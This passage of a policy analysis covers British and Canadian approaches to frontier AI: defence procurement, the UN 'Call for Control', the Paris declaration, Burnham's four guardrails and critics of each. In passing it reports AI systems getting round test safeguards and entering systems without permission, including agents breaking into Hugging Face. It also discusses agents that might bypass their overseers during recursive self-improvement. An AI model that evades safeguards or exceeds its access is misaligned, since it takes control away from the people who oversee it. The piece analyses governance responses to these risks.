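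A buyer can protect itself from sudden changes by keeping a copy of a model on its own secure computers, as the Pentagon did. The supplier then has no access to that copy, but it gradually becomes outdated. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, wants frequent updates instead. City AM's *UK defence chief* quotes him as saying that Britain will have a clear advantage if it can exploit new models "every six months or quicker", and will lose if it can't. Each update would give the supplier another chance to change the model's behaviour. The ministry would have to test every version before using it, and CSIS points out that the ministry still buys AI through a process designed for hardware.

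Using British and Canadian suppliers would reduce this exposure. On 2 December, Narayan announced the first two winners of a scheme that backs British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). For narrow tasks, such as spotting tanks in drone video, a small company with good data may do as well as a frontier laboratory. For general-purpose models, the two governments will probably keep buying from American companies. They would be wise to agree on the supplier's limits on use, the testing of new versions and the terms for ending the contract before their forces rely on a model.

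## International control of the most advanced AI

On 21 September 2026, five days after the Liverpool meeting, Carney signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a statement that a group of national leaders launched at the United Nations. Burnham did not sign it. Burnham has since made human control of AI a theme of his diplomacy, but as of early December no international text on the subject with both men's names has been found. The October partnership between the two governments covers standards, information and testing. Carney has mostly worked with other middle powers, while Burnham has offered Britain as a go-between for all countries, including the United States and China.

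### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, started the Call. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre recruited Carney by text message and got the answer "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes. Ministers from Norway and Canada had already agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle, in a joint statement that the Norwegian government (2026) published in March.

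The text is short. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders point to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and entering real-world systems without permission, which presumably include the break-in at Hugging Face. They then make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
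2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

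The leaders used the word "mandatory" but did not ask governments to pass laws. Without a law, a company can promise to test all its models but cannot be obliged to. The leaders also set no deadline and did not define a frontier model.

The Call also does not limit how fast companies may advance AI, although its sponsors seem to have wanted something stronger. At the launch, Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish. Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have the kind of institutions the Call describes, but the Call only asks them to explore the idea. The weaker wording may have been needed to get Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa all to sign.

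Carney took on no legal obligations by signing it. Canada could require testing for any model sold in the country without waiting for the UN, but his government has not introduced a bill to do so.

### Who signed, and why Britain may not have

Reporters have given the number of countries behind the Call as 20, 21 and "over 20". The launch list has 22 names, but Finland's President Stubb and his prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The list therefore covers 20 countries, which matches the Finnish president's count.

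A day later, when the Dutch government published the text, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission as signatories. There are 21 names besides von der Leyen's, so this count may include Finland twice. Another possibility is that a country joined overnight, because the list was still open. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers rather than their national leaders.

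Canada and Germany were the only G7 members at the launch. Of the 19 countries in the G20, five signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Participation was higher in northern Europe, where seven of the ten members of the Joint Expeditionary Force signed. Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees.

British politicians noticed that Burnham's government had not joined the international call for tougher AI rules. On 22 September, Wingate (2026) reported for the Press Association that the government was under pressure to do so, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules amid safety*. No public explanation for its absence has been found, so any account of the reasons is a guess.

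One guess is that ministers did not want to endorse mandatory testing before release. Reynolds argued in December against making such tests a legal duty, which would have been awkward if his prime minister had called for them in September. Another is that Burnham, who was about to present himself at the UN as a broker between the great powers, did not want to appear on a list that neither the US nor China has joined.

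Britain had also declined to sign the declaration at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, as had the United States. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. That complaint would be harder to make about the Call, which is almost entirely about safety and oversight.

### What human control would mean

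The leaders wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" but didn't define these terms, which have somewhat different meanings. For example, a company might have AI agents write and test code for its next model overnight, and a researcher might read their summary in the morning. She directs the work because she chose the goal. Her oversight depends on the quality of the summary, because if the agents made 5,000 changes, she can't check more than a few. She has control if she can stop the agents and undo what they did, and if they don't bypass her.

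During recursive self-improvement, she could keep directing the process for a long time while gradually losing the rest of her control over it. She would still set its goals every evening, but she would no longer understand it.

Burnham's version is plainer. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his first guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. One advantage is that testers could try to check each part. They can plant a fault and see whether the developer's monitoring catches it, or order an agent to stop halfway through a task and see whether it does.

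Passing such tests is weak evidence that a stronger future system would also be safe. The UK institute told Burnham that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful models. If humans must *always* retain control, it strictly follows that companies should not build those models until somebody can show that humans will control them, but Burnham's statement does not go that far.

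Human control also leaves open which humans are in control. An AI system that did exactly what one chief executive or dictator wanted would be under human control. Burnham partly addressed this by saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future. The Call's signatories could not easily have used that phrase, because several of them do not answer to voters.

### What an international body could do

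Zeff and colleagues compare the leaders' push to the nuclear arms treaties. The three functions in the Call resemble the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The agency sets safety standards, verifies what states declare, and can report a state to the UN Security Council.

Verification is much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it for a bomb takes large, distinctive plants. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so inspectors could count chips and visit data centres. But the same chips also run translation services and film recommendations, and better methods can get more capability out of the same number of chips. Inspectors would probably have to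 test the models as well.

The leaders did not explain how capability thresholds would work. A plausible version would go like this:

1. States agree on a capability that worries them, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and on a test for it.
2. A developer, or its national institute, runs the test on a new model and reports that the model has passed.
3. The international body checks the result, perhaps by asking another country's institute to repeat the test.
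4. It calls the states together. They might demand extra safeguards, ask for a delay, or fail to agree and do nothing.

Even agreeing on the test would be difficult, given how much the choice of problems mattered in the 2025 joint exercise. The report in step 2 would depend on the goodwill of the company and its home country. Under the Call, the body could convene states but not order anyone to stop, so the last step would be a meeting that might not lead to any action.

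### Canada's route

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, two days after Liverpool and three before the Call. Carney had meanwhile discussed AI rules with Emmanuel Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland. He also spent a day in meetings with Støre in Ottawa.

According to Zeff and colleagues, Carney wants a worldwide body for "technology stability", which would help countries settle on shared rules and limits. The name closely resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 and probably has in mind. The board has no legal power. Its members agree on standards for banks, write them into their own laws, and review one another's progress. This arrangement suits countries that would refuse to take orders from an international regulator, but it worked for banking largely because the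 United States, home to many of the biggest banks, took part.

Canada's approach also includes a proposed AI safety organisation for the G7, which could grow as the board did. The G7 founded the board's predecessor in 1999, and the G20 enlarged it ten years later, after the financial crisis. The timing is poor, though, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

On 9 November Canada signed a second text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Only six countries signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. Britain and Google did not sign.

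The Paris signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. A small institute like Canada's could then compare models without testing each one itself.

The companies accepted "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The United States, whose authorities matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI, did not sign.

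In November Carney looked beyond the like-minded countries. He held talks with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and spoke about AI at APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, to which both China and the United States belong. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in July 2025, and has pressed for poorer countries to share in the technology. Beijing would probably find the Call's passage about not widening the gap in access to AI the easiest part to accept, and would find it harder to accept verification inside Chinese laboratories.

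### Britain's route

Burnham addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call's launch. He offered Britain as an honest broker that could draw up global principles and standards for AI, and said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on them. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report of the speech, he argued that Britain would be a good host because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, works with China, India and Brazil, and sits on the Security Council.

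He also said governments should listen to the industry's own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, a warmer response than his spokesperson had given about a week earlier.

Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute seems to have moved Burnham further. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day. At a parliamentary hearing that afternoon, he cited its finding that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The finding fits METR's estimate, published earlier in November, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

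Burnham told MPs that companies might be approaching a point where AI development involved little or no human work. He asked other countries to agree on four guardrails: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the public must be confident that AI serves good ends. He wants the G20 to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact".

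The Prime Minister's Office said the UK institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing, and planned to call Sam Altman. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

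The three texts overlap more than the separate lists of names suggest.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November | Burnham's statement, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Not open for signature |
| Britain | Not on the launch list | Not listed | Its own policy |
| Human control | AI must remain under it | Loss of control is a risk to manage | Humans must "always retain control" |
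| Testing | Mandatory before release | Common methods, with outside evaluators | Independent experts can check developers |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Reporting is urgent | Developers report quickly |
| Where the work would happen | The UN, perhaps with a new institution | Existing networks and national authorities | The G20 |

The main difference on testing is whether it is compulsory. Burnham offered companies the UK institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent and responsible.

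Some officials have begun to connect the two efforts. On 12 November Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreeing to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other. The statement creates no obligations, but Norway co-founded the Call, so Britain evidently doesn't regard the Call as a rival.

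The G20 has a great advantage over the Call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either can block or weaken a compact. In November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the summit, but a Manchester Compact agreed that way would leave out the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### Whether middle-sized powers can set the rules

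Carney told the World Economic Forum in January that middle powers had to act together, because countries that weren't at the table would be on the menu. Applied to AI, the argument is that they can shape the rules without waiting for the United States and China. It appears to need five premises:

1. The leading companies need things that middle-sized powers control.
2. Those countries can agree on common terms and keep to them when a company threatens to leave.
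3. Companies will find it easier to meet the terms everywhere than to treat each market differently.
4. Terms for selling a model will also make its development safer.
5. The United States and China will not undo the result.

There is good evidence that companies need these countries. The EU alone has about 450 million people. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls, and the service returned to Italy within about a month. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML depends on American components, so the US government has some control over what it sells. The UK institute's testing is also valuable, since companies keep giving it models even though no law requires them to.

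Keeping to common terms is harder. A company that might abandon Britain alone, as Reynolds fears, would lose much more by leaving Britain, Canada and the EU together. But each government gains if the others regulate while it stays attractive to the companies. Britain stayed off the launch list, although it has more testing expertise than anyone on it.

Companies sometimes treat markets differently. Meta withheld some of its AI models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A year later it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The benefits of testing may be harder to confine to one market than a product feature, which a developer can switch off for Canadians alone. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities in order to sell it in Canada, the results are also relevant to users of that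 model elsewhere.

The weakest premise is that rules about sales can control what companies do inside their laboratories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no new product for a foreign regulator to keep off the market. Burnham's tipping point would also occur inside a company, possibly long before it sold anything. A developer could use its strongest model only to build the next one and sell a weaker model that met every standard. Britain has some direct authority because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their work in the United States. Several Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download, and import rules cannot stop people from downloading them.

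The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025. The United States can also punish countries for rules it dislikes. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and Carney dropped the tax hours before the first payments were due. A Canadian law on American AI models would risk the same response. Britain is exposed in a different way, because it is trying to build an AI defence partnership with the United States.

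Canada led a similar effort in 1997, when it brought 122 countries to Ottawa to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the trade in mines nearly disappeared and many countries destroyed their stocks. The treaty is the best precedent for middle powers acting alone, but not a very close one. Dozens of countries that made or used mines joined the ban, whereas the companies that build frontier AI are nearly all in two countries that have not signed the Call. The ban also weakened when Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which have all signed the Call, left the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia.

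Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues, more cautiously, that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. The evidence above supports this view for control of development inside the laboratories, but middle powers can do more by themselves on common tests and incident reports for the models they buy.

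Supporters could also argue, more modestly, that middle powers should prepare rules for when the United States and China want them. A serious accident might change minds quickly, and governments would then use whatever draft was ready. Agreement between the two countries is plausible, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged the risks of frontier AI.

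Britain can bring people together, but the agreements that result tend to be non-binding. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten pledges on responsible development that began with a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted them after two months of negotiation, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies made similar pledges at earlier summits.

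### Critics on both sides

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, thinks the leaders have asked for too little. Anthony Aguirre welcomed their calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). In response to the Call itself, Brakel argued for pressing AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*).

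Brakel has found the biggest gap in the Call. Testing before release does not stop a company from using a model internally to improve its successor, and an institution that UN members have yet to "explore" could take years to create. His proposed limit would also be difficult to apply. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so the limit would have to distinguish ordinary programming help from self-improvement, and outsiders would need enough access to check whether companies were complying. The American and Chinese governments are again the best placed to apply pressure. Still, a request for an immediate limit would have given the companies something definite to accept or refuse.

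Breese complains that Britain wants to lead the world before its ministers have agreed on how far rules should go. Burnham's guardrails have not settled that disagreement. Other governments may wonder why they should accept a testing standard that Britain won't put into its own law. Reynolds could answer that an international agreement would remove his objection, because a company could not then escape the rules by leaving Britain. But if every country waits for the agreement before legislating, no country will have tried the rules out.

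Opponents of global rules point to the race with China. Støre said he heard the American president saying that "the only thing that matters" is beating China. If one side accepts limits and the other ignores them, the careful side may fall behind without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to any pause that only democracies observe, but a weak one to sharing accident reports, which takes developers hardly any time.

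The White House also objects to handing control to international bodies that answer to no electorate. The body proposed in the Call could set standards and convene governments, but each government would still make its own decisions. The objection would matter much more if the body could license or forbid models.

Another concern is that expensive tests would protect the companies that can afford them from competition. This seems exaggerated for frontier models, since any company able to spend billions on training can pay for an evaluation. The risk would grow if governments later applied the same tests to small developers, and the Call leaves room for this because it does not define a frontier model.
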